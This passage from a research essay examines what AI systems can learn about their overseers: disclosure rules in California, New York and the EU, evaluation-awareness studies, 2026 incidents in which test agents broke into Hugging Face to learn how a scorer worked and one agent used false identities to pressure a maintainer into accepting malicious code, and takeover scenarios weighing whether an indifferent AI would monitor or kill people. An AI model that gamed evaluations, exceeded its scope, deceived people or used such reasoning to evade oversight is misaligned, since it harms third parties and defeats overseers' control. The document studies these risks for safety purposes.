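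## Documents: what is published about human oversight and what is withheld

An AI can learn little from public data about what people withhold, but people have some control over how much they withhold. Legislators in California and New York have recently required the largest AI developers to publish information about their safety measures, while allowing them to leave some details out. An AI can also read whatever a developer publishes for regulators, journalists and rivals.

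### What a reader can find

Laws and official codes show which officials have power over AI developers, which events must be reported to them and how soon. Some public documents also show how well those officials can do their jobs. Developers can voluntarily follow the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The experts who led the drafting of the code's safety chapter published a statement with the final version in July 2025, which appears in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. They praised the staff of the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these developers, but warned that there were too few of them. They wrote that it was "nobody's job" to follow the frontier of AI development and think about what it meant for the office. They wanted its AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

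They probably had to campaign for more staff in public, but the statement would have been useful to an AI that wanted to know how closely EU regulators were watching.

Safety frameworks are documents in which developers explain how they will judge and manage severe risks from their models. In November 2025, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Governance* (2025) listed frameworks from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. All five were dated between April and September that year, and developers have since replaced some of them. A reader could guess much of what a framework covers without reading it. METR (2025), which evaluates AI models, published an example framework for an imaginary developer. The example is based mainly on the EU code, and anyone may copy it.

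System cards are reports that developers publish with new models, describing what each model can do, how they tested it and what precautions they took. Developers also disclose some of the terms of outside testing, including roughly how much access the testers had. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), outside assessors of OpenAI's GPT-5 Thinking received early versions as well as the final candidates for release.

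Academic papers describe methods of oversight and how those methods fail. The airport studies, for example, give the defender's best policy and the attacker's best reply, but not where the guards are today.

Incident reports are potentially the most revealing documents of all, but developers send most of the legally required ones to officials in confidence.

### What developers may leave out

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework on their websites. The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer uses outside assessors, responds to serious incidents and manages the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms" during internal use. A model may therefore be able to read how its developer plans to deal with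 it evading oversight.

New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) brought the state's RAISE Act close to California's law. The amendment covers the same ten subjects but requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle them. The governor signed it on 27 March 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

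Both states let a developer redact a passage if publishing it would expose trade secrets, weaken the developer's cybersecurity, endanger the public or US national security, or break a state or federal law. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* confirms that New York kept this right in the final act.

The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires developers that follow it to publish only summaries of their frameworks and model reports, and only as far as this helps to assess or reduce systemic risks, which are large-scale risks specific to the most capable models. Developers may remove details "to not undermine the effectiveness of safety and/or security mitigations" or to protect commercially sensitive material. However, they give the AI Office the unredacted framework within five business days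 of adopting it.

| | California | New York | EU code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published | Safety framework; summaries of risk assessments for new models | The same | Summaries of frameworks and model reports, where needed |
| Sent to officials in confidence | Incident reports; summaries of internal-use risk assessments | The same | Unredacted framework; incident reports |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days; 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger | 72 hours; 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |

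The EU code comes closest to addressing the risk that a reader will use a document to get around the safeguards it describes. In California or New York, a developer who wanted to withhold a passage for that reason would have to argue that publishing it would endanger the developer's cybersecurity or the public.

The public learns least about how developers use their most advanced models internally, the information that might be most useful to an AI working inside such a company. An analysis for the California Legislature lists an amendment that removed risk assessments of internal use from the public disclosure requirements. Large developers instead send the state confidential summaries of these assessments, normally every three months.

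Both states require developers to report incidents in which a model uses deception to undermine its developer's controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. An AI could learn from the law that its developer has 15 days to report such deception in California, but it couldn't find out from public records whether anyone had reported it, because both states exempt these reports from their public records laws. According to the full text in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), a state office must send the legislature and the governor an annual report on incidents starting in 2027, but only with anonymised and aggregated information.

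The published framework may not be the one in force, because a developer that makes a material change has 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons for the change.

### What a redaction gives away

In both states, a developer that redacts a passage must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as it can without defeating the purpose of the redaction. This prevents companies from removing embarrassing material without explanation, but it also gives a reader clues about what was withheld.

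Suppose half of all developers run a second check on how their AI systems behave. All of them redact the passage that would show whether they run it, and so do a fifth of the other developers, for unrelated reasons. An AI that finds the passage redacted should raise its estimate that the check exists from 50% to about 83%. If the passage is published in full, the AI can be certain that there is no second check.

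Whether the redaction is useful to the AI depends on the decision it faces. In the 10-or-100 example, the agent takes the extra machines unless it is more than 90% sure that people will intervene. If people intervene exactly when the second check exists, an 83% chance that it exists is too low to stop the agent, which would take the machines with or without the redaction. A more cautious agent, or one with a better safe alternative, might change its plans because of the redaction.

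Developers could prevent this inference by all redacting the same passage. But then the public couldn't tell which of them ran the check either.

### The dispute over openness

California's legislators wrote in the act's findings that they wanted more disclosure because they expected it to "advance accountability, competition, and public trust". Major developers already published frameworks voluntarily, but the legislators thought not all of them reported enough, or consistently enough, to protect the public. They also wanted officials to hear promptly about new dangers. The New York State Senate bill gives many of the same reasons in nearly the same words.

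Publication also makes a developer's promises easier to enforce. Both states prohibit large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their own frameworks. An employee, a rival or a journalist who knows what a company has promised can notice when it breaks the promise. If the framework were secret, only the company and perhaps a few officials could notice.

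This could help even against an AI that reads the framework. In the security games discussed earlier, a defender can gain from publicly committing to a policy, but only if the attacker believes she will follow it. A promise that the company can't lawfully misrepresent is more credible than a claim to be vigilant, though the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

The argument for withholding details is that they could be misused to cause harm. The EU code acknowledges that publishing some details could make safeguards less effective, and the laws in both states make similar exceptions for cybersecurity and public safety. Developers also have commercial reasons for secrecy, unrelated to whether an AI might read what they publish.

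Neither state's findings mention AI systems as possible readers. The leaks that Xu and colleagues studied suggest that this possibility matters most for current details. A developer can often safely publish that it will bring in outside assessors, but it has more reason to hide which records they are reading this week. Publishing a policy is riskier if the policy has a gap, such as a type of job that nobody ever reviews, but publication also makes outsiders more likely to notice the gap and demand that the company close it.

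Redaction also doesn't necessarily keep information from the AI it concerns. A developer must retain the unredacted information for five years, but the redaction clauses don't specify where it must be stored or whether the developer's own models may read it. An AI that helps staff search the company's files might find the full text of a redacted passage. Redaction would then weaken public scrutiny without keeping the information from the AI. The general problem does appear in the EU code's glossary, which lists AI models with access to sensitive resources among possible insider threats.

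### Keeping knowledge out of a model

A developer might instead publish its documents but try to keep its models from learning what is in them. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien and colleagues tried something similar with biological threats, filtering text about them out of the models' training data.

Further training did not easily restore the knowledge that filtering had removed. This is particularly useful for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and train further. But the filtered models could still understand and use the same information when it was in their prompt.

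The method might work about as well for a narrow set of documents, such as technical papers on one type of safeguard. A filter could recognise these documents by their vocabulary, and a model trained without them might be unable to recall how the safeguard works.

General knowledge of people would be much harder to filter out than information about biological threats, which makes up a small part of human writing. Novels, court records, advice columns and complaints about managers all contain information about how people behave, and a developer that removed everything of this kind would have little left to train on. Cotra made a related point about the imaginary company Magma, which would lose much of its model's commercial value if it censored thoroughly.

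A model may also be able to infer what the filter removed. Few people could reconstruct a laboratory procedure from general knowledge, but many could guess that a company reviews unusually large computing jobs. Even if the filter removed every description of such reviews, the model would still have reason to expect them.

Filtering training data does almost nothing to hide current facts from a model. If a company adopts a rule after the model's knowledge cutoff, the model can learn it only from a prompt, a web search or a file it opens. A developer that wants to keep a model ignorant of current oversight therefore has to control what the model can read while it works, which also limits the work it can do.

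### Garrabrant and Shah on modelling people

Some researchers have considered going further and building AI systems that know as little as possible about people. In *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019), Kumar and Garrabrant called for more research on safe AI that doesn't rely on models of human preferences, thought or behaviour. Both had ties to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies AI risk, and Kumar also worked at DeepMind.

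Kumar and Garrabrant's main example is an AI that designs a mass transit system for a new city. The design looks good to the people who examine it. If the AI knows a lot about transport and nothing about people, the design probably looks good because it is good. If the AI also has an accurate model of what people approve of, the design may merely appeal to them. Kumar and Garrabrant compare this to a student who prepares for an exam by studying past papers. The higher her score, the less it may reveal about how well she knows the subject.

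They call this a loss of independent audits, because the AI's output depends partly on the same judgement people use to check it. They also argue that an AI with a good model of human psychology could more easily hide its activities or manipulate people, since it could infer their likely mistakes and the loopholes they might overlook. This danger doesn't depend on the AI's ultimate goals, so it also applies to an indifferent AI.

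But they don't claim their arguments are decisive, and they give several reasons why human models may be hard to avoid. A transit system is for people, so its designer needs to know something about them. Even an abstract puzzle contains some information about whoever wrote it. Turning a vague request into a precise task may also require a system that understands what people mean.

In a conversation with Rohin Shah of DeepMind published in August 2021, Scott Garrabrant said that by calling human modelling "close" to manipulation, he mainly meant that people inspecting an AI would find it hard to tell the two apart. He was less concerned with the AI suddenly switching from one to the other. He thought that with twenty years of serious effort, people might learn to distinguish an AI thinking about physics from one thinking about humans. But he saw no hope of distinguishing an AI using its model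 of humans legitimately from one trying to manipulate them.

Shah was more optimistic about oversight. He argued that how much an AI models people depends mainly on its task, and that physics would require far less human modelling than marketing. He agreed that it was worth steering AI towards tasks that require less of it. But he thought a strategy with very little human modelling was unlikely to succeed, partly because learning general reasoning from humans seemed much easier than developing it without them.

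The two came closest to agreement on what oversight teaches an AI. Feedback may reveal little about people if they only check whether the AI's answers are correct, but if they also judge how it reached them, the feedback will contain information about what they notice, value and misunderstand. Shah guessed that judging the reasoning as well could give a physics AI ten times as much information about humans, though he admitted he had made up the number. It would make little difference in marketing, because the task already involves so much knowledge of people.

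Shah thought the main drawback of avoiding human models was that a developer that kept its AI ignorant of people would have to give up human oversight of how it thinks. Garrabrant didn't deny this drawback, but he thought far more researchers were working on oversight than on AI that doesn't model people.

An AI can learn current as well as general information from the people who oversee it. If an engineer rejects its request for more machines and explains that last night's logs worried her, she has told it something that no public document contains.

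## Tests and incidents: what current AI systems know and seek to learn about their overseers

One of the most basic things an AI can learn about its overseers is whether they are testing it or using it for real tasks. Researchers call the ability to tell the difference "evaluation awareness" and have measured it in dozens of models. If people watch an AI more closely during tests, this ability helps it judge how likely they are to intervene.

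### Telling a test from real use

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) traces these measurements back to the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024. The dataset covers seven components of a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances. For one of them, the model reads short extracts and classifies each as coming from a test or from real use. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) points out that models that did well on the dataset as a whole also tended to do well on a general knowledge exam, so it may partly measure general ability.

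In 2025, Needham and colleagues gave nine leading models longer material, 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources, and asked which came from tests and which from real use. They scored the models by AUROC, the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test transcript as more test-like than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The best result was 0.83 overall and 0.95 for transcripts of agents carrying out tasks.

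A model can do well at recognizing tests simply because it may have seen a well-known benchmark in its training data, or because it may notice that real users rarely write multiple-choice questions. Needham and colleagues include both cues in their classification, which *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) adopts. Needham and colleagues also chose their questions to suit GPT-4.1 and used the same ones for all the other models.

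Li and colleagues chose up to five questions for each model from a list of 20. One was whether a subtly wrong answer would be likely to harm anybody. They tested 12 newer models on 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Scores ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models tested from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones.

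The answers depended heavily on the question. On two sets of realistic work tasks, GPT-5.4 almost never identified a test when asked about the motivation for the task, but nearly always did when asked where the task came from. The style of the transcripts also affected the answers. Every model tested for this effect rated transcripts written by Claude models as more like real use than those written by GPT or Gemini models. Which model wrote a transcript accounted for about 11% of the variation in the scores, though it should have made no difference.

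The main weakness of this method is that researchers have to ask the model whether it is being tested. Li and colleagues treat their scores as an upper limit, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one unprompted. This assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The scores also don't measure whether a model would act on what it recognised. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats detecting a test and behaving differently because of it as separate questions.

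An AI with an AUROC as high as 0.89 could still mistake one test in five for real use. Suppose it misbehaves only when it thinks nobody is testing it, and has a 20% chance of making this mistake in each test. If the mistakes are independent, the chance that it misbehaves in at least one of ten tests is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If the tests are so alike that it recognises either all of them or none, the chance is only 20%. Developers may therefore learn more from a few varied tests than from many similar ones.

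A model told that it is in real use may still suspect a test. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), models whose instructions described the setting as real still put the probability of a test at 15% to 55%. Researchers running a test have a reason to give the same assurance, so the assurance alone is weak evidence.

### What models mention unprompted

Researchers can read the reasoning that a model writes down as it works, instead of asking it whether it recognises a test. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, reported that evaluation awareness had risen from 2% to 20.6% between earlier and later stages of an experimental training run. The main weakness of relying on written reasoning is that a model may recognise a test without writing that down.

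Apollo found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in a test in up to a third of runs designed to reveal scheming. Models that don't write out their reasoning mentioned being tested less than 1% of the time, but according to Li and colleagues, their behavior didn't clearly suggest that they were unaware of it.

Developers report similar measurements in their system cards. In its 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported a rise from 20% to 80% over the course of training. Such figures have limits, because a model's written reasoning may leave out what it has recognised. Li and colleagues cite Anthropic's April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview on this point.

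They also cite the card for Claude Opus 4.7, from the same month, for a different kind of evidence. Researchers find a pattern of activity inside the model that goes with evaluation awareness, weaken or strengthen it, and compare the model's behaviour with and without the change. Behaviour relevant to safety changed in several of these experiments. This is better evidence that awareness affects behaviour than a count of written remarks, but the pattern might also carry other information, such as how artificial a text sounds.

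Models small enough for outsiders to inspect show similar patterns. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could distinguish test prompts from real ones using the internal activity of each of the six open models studied, with an AUROC above 0.7.

All of these studies concern only whether the overseers are running a test. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) describes a test that deals more directly with the oversight itself. An agent gets a task and a set of files, which include one or more monitoring programs. It then has to say whether anything is monitoring it and, if so, which file does the monitoring. An engineer might have added that file yesterday, so reading beforehand would not reveal it. However, the agent looks for the monitor only because it was asked to.

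### The agents that wanted to know how they were scored

In July 2026, AI agents looked for this kind of information without being asked. OpenAI was testing the agents when they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers spend six days examining what the agents had written and done. One of the researchers was Ajeya Cotra, who had imagined the company Magma and its model Alex four years earlier. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) presents their findings and bases its descriptions of what the agents wanted or believed mostly on the reasoning the agents wrote down.

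The test, ExploitGym, measures skill at attacking software. Each agent had to use one specified weakness in a target program to retrieve a piece of data, called a flag, as proof of success. The test's designers estimate that 30% to 40% of the targets can't be exploited in the specified way, which left many agents with a task they couldn't complete honestly.

OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from one another, but the agents found a way to exchange messages. About 1,200 of them sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 later took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

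Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce correct flags without completing their tasks. They were reluctant to rely on these flags because they had read ExploitGym's published paper and concluded that the scorer, the automated system that marks the test, would also check how each agent had obtained its flag. They then put much of their effort into learning how the scorer worked and how to deceive it. METR judges that this was also the main motive for attacking Hugging Face, where the agents hoped to find records of earlier runs. Stealing the answers seems to have mattered less, since many agents already thought their tasks had no honest answer.

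As far as METR could establish, OpenAI's version of the test never made the check that the agents feared, so the agents could have just submitted their flags. They had a public document about the test but didn't know this undisclosed fact about how OpenAI was currently running it. Knowing it would have made most of their search unnecessary.

METR looked at the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during its busiest hour for new participants. Most gave several reasons.

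| Reason for joining the attack | Agents (out of 100) |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

About 60% of the agents were mainly trying to learn about the scorer, and roughly 30% were mainly trying to find solutions or other agents' records. METR used AI to sort the agents' reasons and didn't have time to check the results in detail.

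This is the closest case so far to an AI seeking information about an evaluation to serve a goal that has nothing to do with people. The agents were trying to get a passing score, which depended on how the scorer worked. They were uncertain about that, so they tried to find out. Many recognised that breaking into another company's systems was outside their task, but this rarely stopped them. Nothing in METR's account suggests that they bore Hugging Face any ill will.

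At least one agent weighed the value of information against the risk of getting it, much as decision theory recommends. It had prepared an experiment on the scorer, to run as it submitted its own work. It cancelled the experiment because it was already more than 90% confident of the flag it had, and it estimated that the experiment would help in less than 5% of cases and might carry a 20% risk of spoiling its result.

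The agents were mainly studying a program, however, and paid little attention to the people behind it. This resembles the earlier example of an automatic lock, where an AI that can read the lock's setting gains nothing from learning what the engineers intend. Agents often wrote about getting past automated security checks but very rarely about evading human notice. METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found three to six in which an agent considered alerting people to what was happening, and none did.

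People could also intervene without using the scorer, and on 13 July Hugging Face shut out the agents that were still active. One of them mistook the resulting error for a sign that the service was overloaded and decided to wait for it to recover.

The agents may have had little reason to study people, because their runs lasted days at most. An AI with a ten-year goal would have more reason to. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool had alerted staff on 27 June to suspicious activity in an earlier run of the same test. The staff on call linked the activity to the test and advised that there was no need to stop the run. An AI that expected to continue for months could have benefited from knowing how the staff had interpreted the alert.

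METR's evidence also has limits. The transcripts were too long for three people to read, so the team relied on AI agents to analyse them. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack. METR found errors in the agents' work and couldn't rule out that they had been deceptive. The investigators had also agreed with OpenAI on which questions to answer, and these didn't include how the behaviour arose in training.

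### The agent that studied the people in its way

A second incident that month involved particular people. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had set AI agents a cybersecurity challenge with access to the open internet. AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August 2026, covers 122 runs with seven models. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions that went beyond the test and affected the outside world. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

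In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a publicly used open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, created false identities, and used them to pressure a maintainer to approve the code. The maintainer refused. When someone publicly challenged the agent's proposal, it edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. According to Scientific American, AISI called this the clearest example it had seen of an agent using sustained, potentially deceptive behaviour against a real person without specific instructions to do so.

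The maintainer wasn't supervising the agent but could still stop it. The agent needed a person's approval to reach its goal, so it gathered information about the people who could give that approval. AISI says that the agent was trying to complete its task and that the deception was a by-product.

The agent's research on the maintainers didn't get its code approved. The agent may have misjudged this maintainer, or perhaps no approach would have worked. It may also have learned a lot about the maintainers' past work but little about how one of them would react to a suspicious proposal that week.

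The two GPT-5.6 Sol actions came from a single run, which leaves nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or about one in five. This can't be treated as the model's rate of misbehavior, because the runs weren't independent. One agent had left public messages offering to collaborate, along with accounts and other material that later agents found and used. AISI also couldn't establish when the agents understood that they were dealing with the real world, and its findings so far are mixed.

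### Deliberate search, habit or faulty tests

The agents in both incidents may have deliberately sought the information that would help them most. The near-universal interest in the scorer supports this, as does the agent that cancelled its experiment because the risk was too high. If so, an AI would study people just as readily whenever its success depended on them, as Mythos 5 seems to have done.

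But many agents behaved in ways that are hard to explain as a careful search. They joined the attack on Hugging Face soon after hearing about it, often without a clear idea of how it would help them. Some gave up their own chance of passing so that other agents could learn how the scorer worked. An agent that wanted only to pass its own test would have had no reason to do that unless it no longer expected to pass.

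Habits learned in training could explain this behaviour better. Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever has led to high scores. If looking for weaknesses in the marking has often raised a model's scores, the model may do it whenever a task is hard, without first working out whether the information would be useful. Similarly, a model that has been rewarded for working with others may help them even when doing so puts it at a disadvantage.

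OpenAI's account of the months before the attack fits this reading. In May, OpenAI accidentally gave agents some impossible tasks during training, and they began leaving notes for one another in a shared system. The research model that later led the attack was trained while such a message board existed. CyberScoop quotes OpenAI as saying it had trained this model for persistence and for collaboration between agents.

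The tests were also faulty. Both incidents involved tasks that were impossible or appeared to be, and both organisations had switched off safeguards to measure what the models could do. In some of AISI's runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it couldn't solve the challenge without going beyond its intended scope. But faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, because AISI saw similar behaviour in runs where the agent had everything it needed to solve the challenge as intended.

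These readings are compatible. A faulty test may prompt an agent to look for the scorer out of habit, and the agent may then reason deliberately about how to do so. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the agents' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks, while the company's technical report describes them as a by-product of trying to solve the tests. Both descriptions can be true if the agents sought a passing score by means that defeated the purpose of the test.

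Even so, the difference matters for predicting what an AI will do elsewhere. A general ability to identify and seek useful information would lead a model to investigate a regulator or a night-shift engineer, while a habit of looking for scorers might not.

Researchers could help distinguish between these readings by repeating the tests with the same models after making every task solvable and correcting the instructions. If the behaviour disappeared, faulty tests would be the most likely cause.

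If the agents kept seeking information about the scorer, researchers could show some of them exactly how it worked, in a form they could check. Agents that had been seeking the information deliberately should then stop looking, because nothing they could find would change their decision. Agents acting from habit would be more likely to keep looking. Researchers could also make the information harder to obtain and see whether agents sought it less.

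Researchers could test whether training had created a habit by comparing versions of a model from before and after the period with impossible tasks and shared notes. According to The Decoder, METR wants independent investigations into whether such behaviour can be traced to particular training runs, and whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances. This would now be difficult for the Hugging Face attack because OpenAI has deactivated and encrypted the model mainly responsible, and METR was never able to run it.

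A test closer to the argument about indifferent AI would replace the scorer with a human reviewer whose standards change from week to week. An agent that looked up the reviewer only once might be relying on general knowledge or habit. If it checked again whenever she might have changed her mind, and stopped once her opinion no longer affected the result, it would be treating current knowledge of a person as useful to its goal.

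### How far this is from an indifferent AI

No test or incident so far has involved an AI known to have settled goals that give people no weight. The agents in both incidents were working on tasks people had given them, and nobody has established what, if anything, they wanted for its own sake. They also weren't consistently indifferent to people in how they acted. In the Hugging Face incident, one agent proposed emailing a researcher to ask for access to a dataset, but dropped the idea after another agent vetoed it as social engineering.

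The controlled tests also measure a modest kind of knowledge. *The Reasoning Trap* (2026) divides situational awareness into five levels. It places telling a test from real use at the second level, which it describes as only emerging in the leading models, and reasoning about how one's outputs affect one's own future at the fourth. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control* is more sceptical, calling the evidence on situational awareness conflicted and rating the property "weakly implausible", partly because models failed such tasks in one of the better-designed studies. But the studies it weighs on this point date from 2024 and 2025, and Li and colleagues found higher scores in newer models.

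An AI that knows it is in a test may still not know how closely people are watching or how quickly they will respond. OpenAI says the safeguards on its public products would have detected the attack on Hugging Face, but they weren't in place for the test. Its staff noticed suspicious activity only on 19 July, six days after Hugging Face had shut the agents out. AISI, which also lacked monitoring designed for its test, ended all its runs within an hour of an alert on 28 July.

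## Arguments about how long the need lasts and whether it protects people

In both of the July incidents, people could still stop the agents. An AI in that position has a strong reason to find out whether anyone has noticed it. As an AI became harder to stop, it would need to know different things about people, and eventually it might not need to know anything about them.

### Three periods

Suppose the AI that calculates pi gains power gradually, so that people can easily stop it at first. During that period, it would benefit most from current facts that nobody has disclosed, such as whether anyone is suspicious and whether the staff on duty would act on a warning. It can observe some of this as it works, and it can read the published rules. But it can't observe what an engineer will decide tomorrow, and she may become suspicious if it looks too closely.

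In an open contest, both sides know they are in conflict and neither is sure of winning. The AI would want to know what people can still damage, how strong they think the AI is, and which of them might make a deal and keep it. Much of its older knowledge would stop being useful, because governments may replace ordinary procedures with emergency ones, and no records exist of how officials behave in such a conflict. People would also publish less, and might publish some things to mislead the AI. Cameras and satellites could show it where people had moved their equipment, but not how long they were prepared to fight.

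Once the AI has a decisive strategic advantage, people's power to oppose it no longer gives it a reason to study them, unless it has to watch them to keep that advantage. An AI that stays ahead only while nobody builds a rival would have to look out for large computing projects. It could probably detect these by observation alone, without knowing what the builders were thinking, because data centres need chips, use a lot of electricity and give off heat.

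An AI might not pass through all three periods. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) distinguishes a rapid route to human loss of control from a gradual one, in which AI systems slowly accumulate power and resources. On the gradual route, there may never be an open contest. According to *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), AI's rise might also be slow enough for people to respond for about ten years and then suddenly speed up. People who judged by those ten years would overestimate how much time they had left.

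### When the knowledge stops affecting the decision

In the 10-or-100 example, an agent that took more machines lost everything if people intervened. Suppose instead that intervention destroys only a share e of the 100 units. The agent then gets 100(1 − e) units if people intervene, 100 if they don't, and 10 if it keeps to its own machines.

If e is 0.95, intervention leaves the agent with 5 units, less than the 10 it could have had safely, so it still benefits from knowing what people would do. If e is 0.8, intervention leaves it with 20 units, so it does better by taking the machines even if people are certain to intervene. The threshold is e = 0.9, where intervention leaves it with exactly 10.

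For e above 0.9, an uninformed agent takes the machines as long as p × e is below 0.9, where p is the probability of intervention. Knowing what people would do is then worth

100p(e − 0.9).

When p is higher, the agent keeps to its own machines unless it learns that people won't intervene, and the information is again worth 90(1 − p).

| Share destroyed (e) | Units left after intervention | Value of knowing when p = 0.5 | Highest value of knowing for any p |
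|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 5 | 9 |
| 0.98 | 2 | 4 | 7.3 |
| 0.95 | 5 | 2.5 | 4.7 |
| 0.92 | 8 | 1 | 2.0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

An AI can stop needing to know about people well before they lose their power over it. People who can destroy 90% of what it is trying to gain still have considerable power, but if the AI would act the same way whatever it learned about them, it has no use for the information.

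The threshold of 0.9 depends on the payoffs. If the agent gets s units by keeping to its own machines, the threshold is 1 − s/100. An agent that can safely get 50 units stops needing the information when e falls to 0.5. An agent that can safely get 99 units needs it until e falls to 0.01, when people can destroy only 1% of the larger gain, though the information is never worth much to it.

The result also depends on the agent having only two options. Suppose it can use 20 units on precautions that make intervention harmless, leaving it with 80 units whatever people do. If e is 0.8 and people intervene a quarter of the time, taking the machines without precautions leaves it with the same 80 units on average. An agent that knew what people would do could take precautions only when people were going to intervene, and would average 0.75 × 100 + 0.25 × 80 = 95 units. Knowing is now worth 15 units,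 more than it ever was in the original example. It becomes worthless only when e falls to 0.2, because the precautions then use up at least as many units as they save.

An AI that has already decided to act against people's wishes may still need to know about those people to decide how to do it. How long this need lasts depends on whether there are burdensome precautions the AI would rather avoid.

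### What could prolong the need

An AI that depends on human labour needs people's cooperation, even if they would do badly in a fight against it. Sotala and Yampolskiy point out that an AI can improve its hardware only as fast as people can make it, unless it can automate most of the manufacturing. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, one participant in a conversation with Ajeya Cotra estimates that going from a working prototype of a humanoid robot to 100 million or a billion affordable ones would take 10 to 20 years. They compare this to driverless taxis, which take years to spread even once the technology works, because companies have to build factories and get regulatory approval.

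During those years, an AI would need to know about strikes, shortages and new laws in the places that supplied its chips and electricity. AI might also shorten the wait by helping to design the robots and factories.

Rival AIs could also prolong the need. Suppose one AI controls 48% of military and economic power, a rival controls 47%, and people control the remaining 5%. People couldn't defeat either AI alone, but they could decide which of them wins. Both AIs would have a reason to find out whose side people would take, and to keep checking in case people changed their minds. The earlier calculation of e would leave out this influence if it counted only the damage people could do by themselves.

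People might also matter to an AI after losing such a contest, because they might build another AI. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute makes this argument in *But why would the AI kill us?*. People who have just built one superintelligence may be too weak to challenge it themselves, but the next one they build could be strong enough. An AI that left them alone would have to keep checking what they were doing.

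Soares doesn't think the AI's need for information about people would protect them. Killing the survivors and using them for raw materials sounds much easier to him than building a monitoring system that can catch every attempt to create a rival, even as people try to evade it. Once they were dead, the AI might no longer need information about them.

Some replies to Soares dispute how much the AI would gain by killing everyone. A commenter named Paul guesses that it would increase the AI's resources by only one part in a billion to one part in a trillion. He thinks even a moderately advanced civilisation could reduce the chance of serious trouble from people to less than one in a billion, using less than a trillionth of its resources. Another commenter suggests giving every human several superintelligent AI police officers, which would use little energy compared with what people need to stay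 alive.

Monitoring could therefore use few resources each year and still use more in total than killing, depending partly on how long the AI's goal lasts. Suppose that watching the survivors takes 1 unit of resources a year and killing them takes 50 units once. Watching them would save 40 units if the AI needed ten years to finish a calculation, but killing them would save 950 units if its goal took a thousand years.

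Paul argues that if keeping people alive would take very few of an AI's resources, even a very slight preference about people's survival would outweigh that loss, and he finds it hard to imagine a mind that would reliably have no such preference. Soares answers that his post concerns only AI that is utterly indifferent. His argument holds for such an AI unless people are useful for something, because an AI with no preference about people has no reason to give up even a small amount of resources for them.

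They also disagree about how long an open contest would last. Soares expects a single AI to gain a decisive advantage quickly. Paul thinks people are most likely to die if powerful AI systems fight each other, because a side that expands a few days faster may win a much larger share of everything. Weak AI systems might also kill many people during a takeover, since they may have no other reliable way to make sure people aren't a threat. In a long contest, the AI would therefore still need information about people during what may be the most dangerous time for them.

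### Keeping people as a source of data

A separate argument is that an AI would keep people alive because it could learn from them. This reasoning doesn't depend on people having any power, so it could still apply after the AI had a decisive strategic advantage.

One version of the argument is that an AI spreading through space might meet hostile alien civilisations, or AI systems they had built. It would have no observations of them, but it could study humanity as one example of how intelligent life develops and builds machines. Supporters think many kinds of superintelligence would preserve human history for this reason, including one whose only goal was to make gold atoms. They add that this history can't be replaced once it is lost.

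This argument resembles the one about human counter-power, except that the possible threat to the AI comes from aliens who might be able to stop it. People are valuable to the AI as evidence about those aliens.

Critics reply that the AI would learn less and less from studying people. It could also study other AI systems, which may be more like the ones it would meet, or design new forms of life to test particular ideas. Guesses about how long people would remain worth studying range from one generation to billions of years.

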